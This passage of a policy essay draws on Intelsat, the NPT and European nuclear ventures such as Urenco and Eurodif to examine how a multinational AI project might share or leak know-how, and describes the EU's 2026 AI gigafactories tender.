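On 27 April 2015, at a conference reviewing the treaty, Russia accused the United States and its allies of breaking Articles I and II. Its delegate said that NATO trained servicemen from non-nuclear states to use nuclear weapons and involved those states in nuclear planning. According to Alberque, Russia had first made this charge in the treaty's review process only a year earlier.

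Alberque, a NATO official writing in a personal capacity, replies that both superpowers wrote the articles so that these arrangements could continue. The drafting history supports him on training and planning. Soviet negotiators proposed language that would have restricted both, but withdrew it in September 1966. They also saw the American interpretations more than a year before the treaty opened for signature.

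His case is weaker on what would happen in a war. If an American president released a warhead to an allied pilot, control over it would pass to a non-nuclear state. The United States argues that the treaty would no longer apply by then, but Articles I and II contain no exception for war. The American argument depends on private talks and on Soviet silence. The United States entered its answers in the congressional record on 9 July 1968, eight days after states began signing, so governments outside the talks may not have known what the superpowers had agreed. The Nautilus Institute's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot* (2026) calls the legality of nuclear sharing an "intractable problem".

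### How much depended on Moscow

Soviet opposition was only one reason the Multilateral Force failed. In December 1964, Johnson stopped pressing reluctant allies to join, but the United States kept the option open for almost two more years. The prospect of a treaty then gave it a reason to rule out joint ownership, and the treaty itself made it much harder for a later president to revive the idea.

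West German restraint depended less on Moscow, because American protection and a voice in NATO planning already gave the country reasons to hold back. The Soviet Union contributed by tolerating the alliance arrangements that made a binding renunciation of nuclear weapons acceptable to Bonn. If Moscow had insisted on its 1965 draft, West Germany would have had to choose between joining the treaty and keeping its part in NATO's nuclear defence, and would probably have rejected the treaty.

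The superpowers also needed each other to influence countries outside their alliances. Rusk told Gromyko that the two powers could not force others to sign, but would be in a much better position to persuade them with a joint text. He was thinking of India, Japan and Israel more than West Germany. A NATO fleet could have offered those three countries nothing, and Moscow would not agree to the treaty meant to restrain them while Washington defended the fleet.

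## Intelsat and the promise not to build rival satellite systems

In August 1964, while NATO governments were still arguing over the Multilateral Force, the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries agreed to jointly own a network of communications satellites, which became known as Intelsat. Unlike a nuclear fleet, the network could earn its members money, because it carried telephone calls and television. The founders also said they wanted a single global system, and Washington later used that phrase against members that planned their own satellites.

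### Why the United States shared its lead

The United States could have built the network alone. It had launched its first communications satellite in 1958. In 1962 Congress provided for a private company, COMSAT, to set up a global system with other countries, and the president appointed three of its fifteen directors. COMSAT's share sale in June 1964 raised $200 million, as much as the founders expected the satellites and their control equipment to cost.

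Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) attributes the choice of a shared system mainly to rivalry with the Soviet Union. President Kennedy wanted a quick success in space, and a shared system that served developing countries would win more goodwill there than one the United States imposed. The likely alternative was a private network run by AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, which had little commercial reason to serve poorer countries. Washington also needed other governments to host ground stations and agree on radio frequencies.

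Preventing rivals was one of several aims. A position paper for talks in Rome in February 1964, included in the US State Department's volume of diplomatic documents *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*, listed eight objectives. The first was to get a system working as soon as possible, and the sixth was to have one commercial system "rather than competing systems". The paper noted that American bargaining power might be at its peak while the country had a monopoly on the rockets and the satellite technology.

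### Why the Europeans joined

According to the same paper, Europeans would need several years at best to launch a communications satellite on their own rockets, and many years to launch a competitive system. Forethought reports that European governments had considered threatening to build a rival, but concluded that their technology was not good enough and decided to get the best terms they could.

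COMSAT wanted to deal with European governments one at a time, but the 22 governments of the European Conference on Satellite Communications insisted on negotiating together. The Americans brought in Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. The Europeans accepted American dominance for the first few years in return for part ownership, a chance at contracts, access to technical information and a promise to renegotiate later, when they expected to be stronger.

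The talks nearly ran into trouble over military use. The Pentagon wanted to lease capacity, possibly half of the system, for American government communications. European governments called this a "political non-starter", and Sweden and Austria reportedly said they could not take part on those terms. The United States later set up a separate military system. The Soviet Union objected to American majority control when the two sides met in Geneva in June 1964. It stayed out and in 1971 launched its own organisation, Intersputnik, which remained small.

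### Votes, contracts and technical data

Each member's votes matched its share of the costs, which the negotiators based on forecasts of long-distance telephone traffic. Forethought puts the initial American share at 60.1 percent and its guaranteed minimum at 50.5 percent. The treaty's annex, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), lists 61.0 percent. Later members could hold at most 17 percent in total, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion, so the American share could not fall below 61.0 × 0.83, or about 50.6 percent.

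COMSAT, which cast the American vote, could pass ordinary decisions alone. On fourteen listed matters, including budgets, charges, launches and the type of satellite, it needed at least 12.5 percentage points of the vote from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5 points, so some Europeans had to agree. The Europeans had 30.5 points and could block a decision on these matters if they all voted together.

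The European members could not block the early satellites for long. If the members had not agreed on a satellite type, budget, contract or launch for the first phases within 60 days, the support the United States needed beyond its own share dropped from 12.5 to 8.5 points. At the founding shares, it could then go ahead with Canada, Australia and Japan and without any European votes. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

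COMSAT managed the system and bought the satellites from other companies. It had to choose the best equipment at the best price, and could spread work among members in proportion to their shares only when bids were comparable. American firms won almost all the work at first. The CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970) reports that foreign companies got none of the work on the first generation of satellites, 3 percent on the second, 6 percent on the third, and between 28 and 37 percent on the fourth.

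Members could use inventions and data from Intelsat's contracts without paying royalties, but only to make equipment for Intelsat. The rule did not cover rockets, so a French company could learn a good deal about building satellites this way but nothing about launching them.

### What the single-system promise bound members to

The 1964 agreement uses the phrase "single global commercial communications satellite system" only in its preamble. No article forbade members to build their own satellites, and any member could leave on three months' notice if it settled its debts. Forethought writes that the agreement disallowed regional systems, but the text does not go that far. Members did promise to cooperate in accordance with the preamble's principles, so the United States could argue that a competing system broke the agreement. This promise was weaker than West Germany's in 1954, which named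 the weapons the country would not make.

The United States enforced the promise through its control of rockets. A directive of September 1965 restricted American help with foreign communications satellites. The revised version, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338 (Revised)* (1967), let officials refuse technology or launches for any use "inconsistent with the concept of" a single global system. They would decide case by case and did not have to accept the applicant's account of its plans.

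### The settlement of 1973

The promised renegotiation began in February 1969 and produced a permanent agreement that took effect on 12 February 1973. Under the text in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), no governor on the board could cast more than 40 percent of the votes, however much its country used the satellites. An important decision needed either two-thirds of the votes, from at least four governors, or the support of all governors but three. With 40 percent, the United States could prevent a two-thirds majority, but it needed three other governors to join it in blocking the second route, so it no longer had a guaranteed veto.

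COMSAT stayed on as the contractor managing the system for six years, until early 1979. Contracts now went to open international tender, and the rule that work be spread in proportion to shares disappeared.

The new preamble still called a single global system the aim, but Article XIV set out how members could build separate ones. A member planning a domestic system had to consult Intelsat's board about radio interference and orbital positions. A member planning an international system had to consult the assembly, in which each country had one vote, about those issues and about whether the system would cause "significant economic harm" to Intelsat. Both bodies could only make recommendations and had six months to do so. Systems built solely for national security needed no consultation.

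### How long Intelsat was almost alone

Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and reached global coverage in 1969. According to Forethought, it kept a near-monopoly of international satellite communications for more than a decade. The first separate systems were domestic ones, in Canada in 1972 and the United States in 1974. Eutelsat, a European organisation, began operating the first regional system in 1982. The United States had insisted on a single system, but in 1984 President Reagan helped to end it by allowing American companies to compete with Intelsat internationally. By the time Intelsat's members privatised it in 2001, fibre-optic cables had taken much of its telephone traffic.

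The promise probably did little to prolong the near-monopoly. For most of that time, no Western country except the United States could put a communications satellite into the necessary orbit, though France and West Germany had already shown that they would try.

### Symphonie and the American launch conditions

In June 1967 France and West Germany, both founding members of Intelsat, merged their national plans into Symphonie, a project for two communications satellites over the Atlantic that would cover Europe, most of Africa and parts of the Americas. According to the CIA, the two governments wanted to build up their aerospace industries and win more Intelsat contracts. France in particular wanted to keep Europe from having only a minor role in the global network. The project strengthened their bargaining position in the coming renegotiation of Intelsat, where France was a leading advocate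 of regional systems.

Symphonie's estimated cost rose from $40 million in 1967 to almost $130 million in 1970, partly because the two countries insisted on splitting the work equally. With Belgium paying 4 percent, France's part came to about $62 million, five times its $12 million share of the original Intelsat budget. France clearly did not treat Intelsat membership as a substitute for its own industry.

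The partners planned to launch Symphonie on Europa II, a rocket that several European countries were developing together. In 1968 they also asked NASA for two launches. NASA offered to sell the launches if both sides agreed that the satellites were experimental. Symphonie's directors took this as a refusal to launch any commercial successor, and stayed with Europa II. The rocket failed in November 1971, and the European governments cancelled it in April 1973.

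In an agreement of June 1974, France and West Germany confirmed that Symphonie was experimental and promised to follow Intelsat's decisions if it ever went into regular service. An American rocket launched the first satellite that year. Badenoch points out in *The unfinished Symphonie* that the launch contract limited Symphonie to experimental and humanitarian uses, which ended hopes of a commercial competitor to Intelsat.

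### Ariane

The United States had meanwhile changed its terms for larger European systems. In October 1970 the State Department told European negotiators that it would launch a regional system unless Intelsat found against it. The Europeans took this to mean that only a two-thirds vote against them could stop a launch. Four months later the department said that two-thirds would have to vote in favour. Intelsat then had 77 members, so if all voted, the Europeans would need 52 supporters instead of 26. Intelsat's advice was not binding under the new treaty, but the United States now intended to treat it as binding when deciding whether to sell a launch. COMSAT and American aerospace companies had pressed for a harder line.

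In July 1973 European governments agreed to build their own rocket, Ariane. André Lebeau, a former president of the French space agency, argued that they would never have done so if the Americans had sold the two Symphonie launches without conditions. This is plausible, because the decision remained uncertain to the end and the American position gave the rocket's supporters their best argument. Selling a launch would not have revealed how the rocket worked, so concern about missile technology cannot explain the conditions, which mainly protected Intelsat and the American satellite industry.

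But France had wanted an independent launcher for years, and it already had its own rockets and a launch site in French Guiana. Venditti (2019) attributes the failure of earlier European efforts to the member states' complicated industrial, financial and political demands, which American policy had not caused. The other governments also needed more than a grievance to take part. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, each large country wanted something different from the new European Space Agency. West Germany wanted a leading part in Spacelab, a laboratory for the American Space Shuttle; Britain wanted a maritime communications satellite; and France wanted the rocket. The 1973 package included all three.

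American policy probably helped France find partners to pay for a rocket it already wanted. France could not afford Ariane alone, so it looked for partners, as it had in 1958 when it sought German and Italian money for an enrichment plant. This time the partnership lasted, and Western Europe entered satellite launching.

Ariane first flew in 1979, and Arianespace, the company that sold its launches, began business in March 1980. It soon launched satellites for both Intelsat and its competitors, so a company that wanted to compete with Intelsat no longer needed an American rocket. Arianespace (2021) dates its first launch for Intelsat to October 1983 and counts 58 Intelsat satellites up to Intelsat 36. In June 1988 the first Ariane 4 carried the first satellite of PanAmSat, a private American rival to Intelsat (Arianespace, *A boost for civil and military communications*, 2005).

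Cheap American reactor fuel had helped persuade most Euratom members to drop a shared enrichment plant. American rockets were also cheaper than European ones, but the conditions attached to them gave even reluctant governments a reason to pay more. In December 1971 they had agreed to prefer European launchers even at prices up to 25 percent above those of foreign ones.

### From satellites to frontier models

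Forethought proposes Intelsat as a model for a joint AI project and argues that it showed several states can build a commercially and strategically important technology together. The commercial side carries over fairly well, because frontier models earn revenue and a pool could offer its members service and returns on their investment as well as influence. Intelsat's founders also took only two years to get from the American law to a signed agreement, largely because they started with a small group and left the hardest questions for later.

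Military use would be harder to exempt from an AI agreement than it was from Intelsat's. Intelsat could let members run separate satellites for national security because those satellites did not compete for its telephone traffic. But a frontier model trained for intelligence work could also write software or run a business, so a member could use the same exemption to build a rival model and sell access to it later.

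The United States was also in a stronger position in 1964 than it is in AI today. It needed its allies' consent for frequencies and ground stations, but it didn't need their technology. American AI developers now depend on chips made by TSMC in Taiwan and on chipmaking machines from ASML in the Netherlands. Forethought expects this dependence to win allies better terms, though perhaps after slower negotiations. The dependence would also make a policy like the one on Symphonie harder to repeat. Washington alone could refuse a rocket launch, but withholding advanced chips from an ally's laboratory would depend partly on Taiwanese and Dutch cooperation.

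Governments had more control over satellites than they have over AI. The American government had a monopoly on the country's rockets, and it created COMSAT before AT&T could build a satellite network. Private companies already own the leading AI models and most of the chips, so governments pooling their AI efforts would have to contract with those companies, buy them out or compete with them.

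## How know-how left shared nuclear plants and could leave a shared AI lab

Intelsat let its members use the inventions from its contracts for free, but only to make Intelsat equipment. If that knowledge spread, the likely harm was commercial competition, whereas the spread of uranium enrichment or reprocessing know-how could lead to another weapons program. European governments nevertheless set up three joint ventures in these fields between 1957 and the mid-1970s. Eurochemic, a reprocessing company, trained its members' specialists and shared its technology with them. Urenco, which enriches uranium in gas centrifuges, shared its technology among three governments and tried to keep it from everyone else. Eurodif supplied its members with fuel from a French enrichment plant but left the key technology with France.

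### Eurochemic trained its own competitors

Thirteen European governments founded Eurochemic in December 1957 as the intended nucleus of a European reprocessing industry, and built its plant at Mol, Belgium. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *History of the Eurochemic Company, 1956-1990* (1996), the company trained large numbers of specialists, opened a pilot plant in 1966 and helped the advanced countries of Western Europe share reprocessing technology.

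No rule stopped a member from building its own plant. By Eurochemic's own account, its main partners, France and West Germany, left soon after the plant opened because they wanted to reprocess fuel themselves on an industrial scale. The plant at Mol could handle at most 60 tonnes of uranium a year, too little to compete with large national plants, and it had stopped reprocessing by 1975.

The political scientist Lawrence Scheinman thinks it unfair to call this a failure. In *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2004), a reprint of his 1981 article, he points out that Eurochemic's job was to teach reprocessing, and it did so. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *EUROCHEMIC 1956-90* (2019) also praises the training but says the company was "unable to promote a joint industrial policy". Either way, the members jointly paid for skills that the larger ones then used separately. France was already separating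 plutonium for its weapons, so Eurochemic did not make it an entrant, but West Germany and the smaller members had more to learn.

The United Reprocessors Group, a looser arrangement formed by Britain, France and West Germany in the early 1970s, did more to hold back a national plant. It owned no plants and existed mainly to prevent overcapacity. One of its first acts was to persuade West Germany to postpone a commercial reprocessing plant. When the Germans returned to the project, at Gorleben, they faced opposition at home and American pressure to wait longer. Members needed unanimous consent to transfer technology to other countries, except for laboratory-scale transfers. Scheinman notes that these transfers had little commercial importance but mattered a good deal for proliferation.

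### The Treaty of Almelo

Far fewer people understood enrichment than reprocessing, which made enrichment know-how easier to keep within a pool. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had each made progress with gas centrifuges when they signed the Treaty of Almelo on 4 March 1970. The treaty (text in the UK government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process*, 1971) gave each country the right to an equal stake in joint companies that would build and run the plants. A Joint Committee with one representative from each government supervised the companies and decided everything unanimously. It had to approve any export of equipment, any licence and any transfer of information outside the three countries.

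Article III barred members from exploiting the centrifuge commercially outside the joint companies. A member that wanted to start a new commercial research program had to offer it to the companies first, and could go ahead alone only if they did not accept within four months. It then had to offer them the results before using them itself. In return, the companies had to meet enrichment orders from customers in any member country, provided the customer's country supplied any extra finance the other members would not.

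At Almelo, the three governments gave up separate commercial use of the technology. Scheinman writes that none of these ventures required members to give up national work on it, but that is true only of research. The governments also promised that nothing from the project would help any non-nuclear state, including West Germany and the Netherlands, acquire nuclear weapons. A member could withdraw after ten years with a year's notice, but the rules on secrecy and weapons would still apply until the members agreed on how to maintain them.

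The three countries soon pooled less than they had planned. Each had spent heavily on its own centrifuge and refused to abandon it for a common design, so in 1974 they agreed that each could continue developing its own. At first they invested equally in every plant, but by the mid-1970s the host country was paying two-thirds, and by 1981 national ownership of each plant had reached 90 percent.

The veto still worked for open sales. In 1975 West Germany contracted to sell Urenco's enriched uranium to Brazil. The Dutch government objected that the contract did not restrict extracting plutonium from the spent fuel or storing it. West Germany had to renegotiate, and Brazil agreed to store any such plutonium under an acceptable international scheme.

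### How Khan got past the rules

An annex to the treaty set minimum standards of secrecy, which each government enforced on its own territory. Visitors to restricted areas needed clearance from their own state and written accreditation. The Joint Committee had to be told without delay if secret material from the joint work was lost or disclosed, or was reasonably suspected to have been. Only the country where the breach happened could investigate and prosecute.

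Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined FDO, a subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner, in 1972. Norman Lamont, a junior energy minister, gave the British parliament an account of the case (Hansard, 1979). Khan worked for FDO for about three years and worked briefly as a translator at the Almelo plant. Under the rules of the three governments behind Urenco, citizens of other countries needed the Joint Committee's express agreement to see confidential information. Nobody asked the committee to clear Khan, and nobody told it when he returned to Pakistan in 1975.

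The Dutch Ministry of the Interior's *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021) reconstructs how Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO, warned about his colleague Khan. In 1975 he twice telephoned FDO's parent company anonymously about a foreign colleague. In 1976 he raised the matter with his manager, but only in general terms, because he knew the manager got on well with Khan. That September, after Khan had left for good, Veerman described his suspicions in detail to the parent company's directors, with an official of the Dutch security service present. The following summer he showed FDO's management a letter in which Khan asked him to photograph secret items.

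In October 1977, FDO applied for permission to dismiss Veerman, citing a lack of work, and he lost his job the next July. The Dutch national ombudsman found in 1986 that the dismissal was not directly linked to his informing the security service. The country's whistleblower authority later concluded that the dismissal was probably connected to his warnings.

The Dutch security service therefore knew of detailed suspicions by September 1976. Britain was still asking for a full report in April 1979, after allegations had appeared in the press. The Dutch government gave its partners interim findings that June and a confidential report in October. Lamont said Britain had received no satisfactory explanation for the delay. The original Dutch report, the Bos working group's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)* (2005), became public only in December 2005.

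The Joint Committee concluded that its rules were adequate in principle and that the governments had to apply them more thoroughly. But the rules themselves also had a weakness, because they relied on the government that would be most embarrassed by a breach to report it. Urenco could block a German sale to Brazil because West Germany had to ask, but it had no such chance with Khan because FDO did not ask about him.

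According to the Carnegie Endowment (2013), agents of both Pakistan and Iraq stole Urenco's technology in the 1970s and 1980s, and Urenco's three member governments later took steps to protect it better. The stolen technology helped Pakistan develop the nuclear weapons it tested in 1998, although no Urenco member became a nuclear-weapon state through the project.

### Fuel without the technology

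Eurodif's members were France, Italy, Spain, Belgium and Iran. Each had a right to enriched uranium in proportion to its investment. Only France held the technology for the barriers, the porous membranes that separate the isotopes in a gaseous diffusion plant. The other members shared in less sensitive technology and in equipment orders, and saw the data they needed for joint decisions.

Scheinman considers Eurodif a better model than Urenco for preventing proliferation, but expects it to appeal mainly to states that want fuel and care little about the technology. Even those states could find the terms rigid, because members had to pay for their share whether or not they needed it. Italy's reactor program fell behind, and in 1980 the French partner, Cogema, agreed in principle to take over part of Italy's stake. Italy's stake would fall from 23 to 16 percent and Cogema's would rise from 42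 to 51 percent, giving France a majority.

Iran's membership ended in a long dispute. The Shah's government had lent France about $1 billion for the plant and bought an indirect stake of about 10 percent. After the 1979 revolution, the new government stopped its payments and demanded the loan back. It later asked for its uranium too, but France refused to deliver it. The two governments settled the financial claims in 1991, but Iran never received any fuel. Iranian officials have since cited the affair as a reason to enrich uranium at home.

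Eurodif did keep its own technology from Iran, but Iran later obtained centrifuge technology leaked from Urenco through Khan's network, which gave it the means to build its own enrichment plant. Iran may well have wanted one in any case, but the dispute gave it a respectable argument for building it.

### Nuclear assistance and the decision to build a bomb

Several political scientists have tested statistically whether nuclear help leads to weapons programs. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) used civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found that countries receiving such help were more likely to start a weapons program, especially if they also faced security threats. Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) found that countries were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons if they received a narrower category of "sensitive" assistance, which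 covers help with weapon design, supplies of weapons-grade material, and help building enrichment or reprocessing plants. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) examined the IAEA's technical aid since 1972 and found a similar link between aid for the nuclear fuel cycle and the pursuit of weapons.

The main objection is that a government that already wants a bomb has more reason to ask for help, so help and weapons programs would appear together even if the help changed nothing. Because so few states have pursued nuclear weapons, statistical controls can only partly separate the two explanations, and a handful of cases can change the estimated size of the effect. Japan built a reprocessing plant with French help and made no bomb. Pakistan's leaders decided to seek one in 1972, before Khan offered them his services.

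Pakistan's case suggests that know-how matters most when a government already wants nuclear weapons and lacks a way to make them. Allies content with a pooled AI project could therefore safely share a lot of know-how with each other, but they would have to worry about who else their employees and suppliers might help.

### What could leave an AI lab

A shared AI lab could lose several different things, and they would not be equally useful to the recipient.

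| What leaves | What the recipient could do | Nearest nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | run and modify one model indefinitely | enriched uranium, if using it did not deplete it |
| Training methods | train new models, given compute and data | centrifuge designs |
| Staff | apply those methods and solve new problems | specialists from Eurochemic |
| A computing site on a member's soil | train or run models after a break with the pool | a plant whose host expels its partners |

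*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that someone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards through further training, and that the developer cannot recall the copies. But the weights alone are not enough to reproduce the model from scratch, which also takes the training data and code. A stolen model would therefore be valuable at once but lose much of its edge as newer ones appeared. Stolen training methods would let a country with enough chips build its own successors to the model, but would be useless to a country without them.

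Researchers carry many of these methods in their heads. Arthur Mensch left Google DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix left Meta, to found Mistral in Paris in 2023. Of the Google researchers who designed the Transformer, Aidan Gomez later co-founded Cohere in Toronto and Llion Jones co-founded Sakana AI in Tokyo. These were ordinary career moves, which a democratic government would find hard to forbid. Even more researchers might leave a pool than leave a private company, because members would second them to it and expect them back.

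Know-how can also leak through suppliers and customers. In January 2024 a copy of an unreleased Mistral model appeared online. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. Like Khan, the employee worked for a partner company and had access through its ordinary business.

Computing sites raise a different problem, because a host government can seize one without copying anything. An expert group warned in a report for the IAEA (2005) that a shared enrichment plant in a country without the technology could provide cover for a secret parallel program, since the country would have legitimate reasons to train engineers and buy equipment. A member that hosted a large AI data center would likewise acquire skilled operators, a power supply and thousands of advanced chips. If it broke with the pool, its partners might be able to delete the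 weights remotely, but they could not remove the chips.

### The price of restricting access

The IAEA's expert group distinguished four levels of access to a shared plant's technology: full access, knowledge of how to assemble and maintain the equipment, knowledge of how to operate it, and none. It judged that wider access makes the technology more likely to spread. A shared AI lab could have similar levels. Some members might see the training methods, others might hold a copy of the weights, and the rest might use the models only through remote servers.

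Limiting the number of organisations that hold the weights could make a loss much less likely. Suppose ten organisations hold them, and each has a 2 percent chance per year of losing them. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one loss in five years is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 percent. With only two organisations, it falls to 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 percent. The real risks would not be equal or independent, but a pool that gave every member's government, contractors and universities a copy would have many more places to guard than a single company.

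The eight organisations without a copy would also gain less from the project. They could not train their own experts on the most advanced work or continue alone if the others expelled them, and they would find it hard to check what the model had learned. A government that mainly wanted a reliable service, as most of Eurodif's members did, might accept this, but one that feared dependence would have little reason to close its national lab.

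Secrecy can even make it hard to judge whether joining is worthwhile. In 1971 the United States offered to share gaseous diffusion technology with a multinational enrichment consortium, but would release the classified details only after the members committed to building a plant. Scheinman reports that the Europeans objected to this condition rather than to the multinational requirement. They suspected the United States wanted to prevent an independent European industry. Three years later the United States made an offer that included centrifuges and dropped the conditions, but by then Urenco and Eurodif were under way and few governments were interested.

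An AI pool would face the same difficulty with a government that wanted to see the shared lab's methods before giving up its own lab. If the pool showed them and the government then declined to join, the pool would have helped a competitor. Splitting custody of the weights among members might reassure them about being cut off, but it would not solve this problem, which arises before a government joins.

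### What outsiders can get without joining

A state can also obtain strong models without joining a pool or stealing anything, because companies such as DeepSeek in China and Meta in the United States have published their models' weights. Özcan and colleagues note that in 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task, and expected the gap to close rapidly. By mid-2025 an update to DeepSeek's R1 model had brought it close to the leading closed models again.

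The leading labs also have stronger models they have not released, so outsiders are further behind the frontier than such comparisons suggest. But outsiders can narrow the gap through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In early 2025 OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models.

Distillation weakens the case for relying on restricted access. No one could learn anything about Eurodif's barriers from its fuel, but developers can use one AI model's answers to help train another. A pool could limit queries and watch for suspicious use, but it would also want members and paying customers to use its models heavily.

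For a country that only wants to use good models, membership may therefore provide little more than a temporary lead. To persuade such a country not to train its own, a pool would have to offer something a free download does not, such as guaranteed computing capacity, early access to the strongest systems or a say in how the lab develops them. However, the supply of free models is uncertain. The Chinese company Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models but has kept some of the strongest closed. Other developers could do the same, and a government that distrusts Chinese models has fewer to choose from.

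But downloadable models could also make it easier for a country to accept giving up its own lab. Iran had no claim on another enrichment plant when its dispute with France began. A country that left an AI pool, or lost its access, could run a recent downloadable model on its own computers while it decided what to do next. It would still depend on others to publish better models, so it would not be an entrant.

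## The EU's AI gigafactories

The EU has a program to provide guaranteed computing capacity, one of the benefits that could make a pool worth joining. Private companies will build and own up to seven AI gigafactories, which are very large computing sites. The EU and its member states will help finance them by promising to buy some of their computing time. The governments are pooling their purchases of compute, but the program does not include a shared laboratory or model.

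### From AI factories to gigafactories

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), an EU body in Luxembourg, runs the program. Its board consists of the European Commission, 38 participating states and three private members, according to its slides. EuroHPC JU already oversees 19 smaller "AI factories", which give researchers and young companies access to public supercomputers and expert help. EUbusiness reports that the first seven involved 15 member states and that the EU paid half the cost. Some countries shared a site, including Portugal, Romania and Türkiye, which joined the one in Barcelona. The most powerful AI factory, JUPITER in Germany, has the computing power of about 24,000 H100s, the chip from the American company Nvidia that EuroHPC JU uses as its unit of measurement.

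In February 2025, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced that the EU would mobilise €20 billion for much larger sites. An informal call drew 77 proposals for 60 sites in 16 member states, according to the Commission. After this response, the EU raised the number of sites it would support to seven, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*.

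The Commission had intended to publish the formal call at the end of 2025, but the legal basis, Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150, dates only from January 2026. EuroHPC did not open the tender until 30 July 2026.

### How the joint purchase works

The regulation allowed public authorities either to pay part of the cost of the computing equipment or to commit to buying computing time. The tender uses only the second method, which works in five steps:

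1. Governments sign a joint procurement agreement with EuroHPC and say how much they will spend. Eighteen member states have signed. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* lists ten of them as participants and eight as contributors.
2. Consortia of companies, investors and public bodies bid to build a site in a member state that has committed money.
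3. EuroHPC ranks the bids with the help of independent experts and signs contracts with the winners.
4. Each winner raises the capital and has up to 18 months to open its site. The public buyers then pay in instalments over five years.
5. If the EU finds more money after 2027, the winner expands the site and the public buyers purchase more time.

The specifications, EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), divide the sites into two lots.

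| | Lot 1, medium sites | Lot 2, large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | up to 4 | up to 3 |
| Minimum size at opening, in H100 equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum size after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per site, first phase | up to €100 million | up to €200 million |
| Further EU money per site for expansion | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |

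Newer chips each count as more than one H100, so a site could meet these minimums with far fewer chips. The 100,000-chip minimum applies only to the large sites, and only after expansion, although Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, reported that every gigafactory would house at least that many.

### Announced money and committed money

The Commission presented the program as worth about €30 billion, with up to €10 billion from public budgets and at least €20 billion from private investors. The EU's half of the public money is €5 billion, but only €1 billion of that comes from the current budget and is legally committed. The other €4 billion depends on the 2028–2034 budget, which the EU has not yet adopted.

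Member states must at least match the EU's contribution, so the first phase should bring in about €2 billion of public money, a fifth of the announced amount. France has promised €100 million for a French site, and Portugal has set aside up to €200 million, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026). Each figure is just enough to match the EU's first-phase money for one site. In November, some governments still had not completed their commitments. The Commission estimates that the public purchases will attract €20 billion of private money.

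The EU can also pay at most 17 percent of the cost of a site's computing equipment. EuroHPC estimates that a gigafactory will cost at least €4–5 billion in total. Even if equipment accounted for the entire cost of a €5 billion site, the EU could pay only €850 million, less than the €1 billion ceiling for a large site. To reach the ceiling, a consortium would have to buy about €5.9 billion of equipment.

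### Bids and delays

Bids for both lots were due on 12 November 2026. On 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had postponed the deadline to 3 December after receiving no offers. The lack of offers is weak evidence of low interest, because three weeks remained and consortia often submit bids of this size just before the deadline. EuroHPC JU later gave bidders for the medium sites until 4 February 2027, so that all governments could finish their budget procedures. For technical reasons, it also discarded every bid already in the system, and bidders for either lot had to submit again.

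Several groups have announced plans to bid. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) reported on 16 November that Nokia, Telia, Verda, Nscale and Skeleton had formed a Nordic-Baltic consortium. All the EU's Nordic and Baltic members have signed up for the medium lot, so this group probably has until February to bid. Portugal has planned a bid for a site at Sines, on its Atlantic coast. Lockwood describes an earlier plan in which Portugal and Spain proposed a joint site at Móra la Nova, in Catalonia, led by the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica. Companies in France and Germany have also drawn up plans.

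In the Czech Republic, the telecoms company České Radiokomunikace (CRA) wants to turn a data center it is already building near Prague into a gigafactory. Sedlák's *Sliby vs. realita* quotes Jan Kavalírek, who handles regulation for the project, as saying that another unexpected delay did not look very professional. CRA has signed agreements with Spain's Multiverse Computing and Germany's Polarise, which together want tens of megawatts of capacity. Because CRA already has customers and a building under construction, it may well build a large site even if its bid fails.

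### Who may join and who gets the computing time

Non-European companies may join a consortium but not lead it. EU companies and citizens must control the coordinator, which manages the project. The site must be in a member state, and its operator must be established in one. Other partners can come from a list of eligible countries that includes the United States, Britain, Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates, but not China. Consortia may not subcontract core technical operations or data processing to companies established outside the EU.

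The public buyers receive a guaranteed share of each site's computing time, and the consortium sells the rest. EuroHPC JU said in an earlier set of answers that each member state decides how to use its own share. At the large sites, the first contract reserves 60 percent of the public time for services for developing and training models. The other 40 percent goes to ready-made AI services, meant mainly for public administrations and small companies. At the medium sites, the public time is split evenly between the two types of service.

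The private customers can include American cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The tender lets big "anchor customers" run their part of a site themselves, and the services they sell may be exempt from the program's sovereignty conditions. Operators must still screen all users, including the anchor customers' clients. If a foreign entity's access raises security concerns, a public oversight body must approve it.

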